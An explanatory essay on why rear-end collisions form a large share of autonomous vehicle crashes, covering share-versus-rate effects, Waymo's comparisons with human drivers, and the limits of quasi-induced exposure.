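Rear-end collisions are the most common type of crash in California's AV crash reports. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) examined 322 reports and found that rear-end crashes were frequent, while severe crashes tended to happen at junctions. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of 114 crashes in which rear-end collisions at junctions were among the most common types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), in most of the crashes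 that companies reported between September 2014 and March 2017, another vehicle rear-ended the AV, usually at or near zero speed.

AVs can be hit from behind in a larger share of their crashes than human drivers are, even if other drivers hit them from behind no more often over the same distance. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes over some distance, and in two of them another car runs into the back of theirs. If AVs are also hit from behind twice over that distance but avoid seven of the other eight crashes, they have three crashes in total. The share from behind rises from 20 to 67 per cent.

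AVs seem to avoid many other crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises a comparison of 7.1 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks. Waymo's rate was 80 per cent lower for crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent lower for crashes reported to the police. A later analysis of 56.7 million miles divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Those reductions would raise the share of AV crashes that are rear-end even if drivers behind AVs behaved as they always had.

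Another comparison, based on third-party liability insurance claims, also found far fewer claims involving AVs. It is a poor measure of how people follow AVs, because a driver who rear-ends another car is usually liable.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares types of crash, using reports from every company that has to file them with the US government. It uses no mileage data, so it can't estimate crash rates. For crashes in which an AV is hit from behind, it uses quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a group drives from how often its members are the innocent party in a crash. The method normally assumes that innocent parties are a random sample of traffic, which is doubtful here because an AV that brakes unexpectedly could be the innocent party more often without driving more.

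Even a reliable crash rate per mile would not show whether people follow AVs more closely. Robotaxis work on city streets, where they stop often, and each stop risks a rear-end crash. They may also stop where a person would have rolled forward. A driver who expects the car ahead to go, and looks away to check for traffic, can hit it despite having left a normal gap.

Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how far apart the cars were before the AV began to brake. An AV's sensors record the vehicle behind it, so companies probably have this information for many of the crashes. They could compare it with the distances in similar stops that ended safely, and with the distances drivers keep behind human-driven cars on the same streets.
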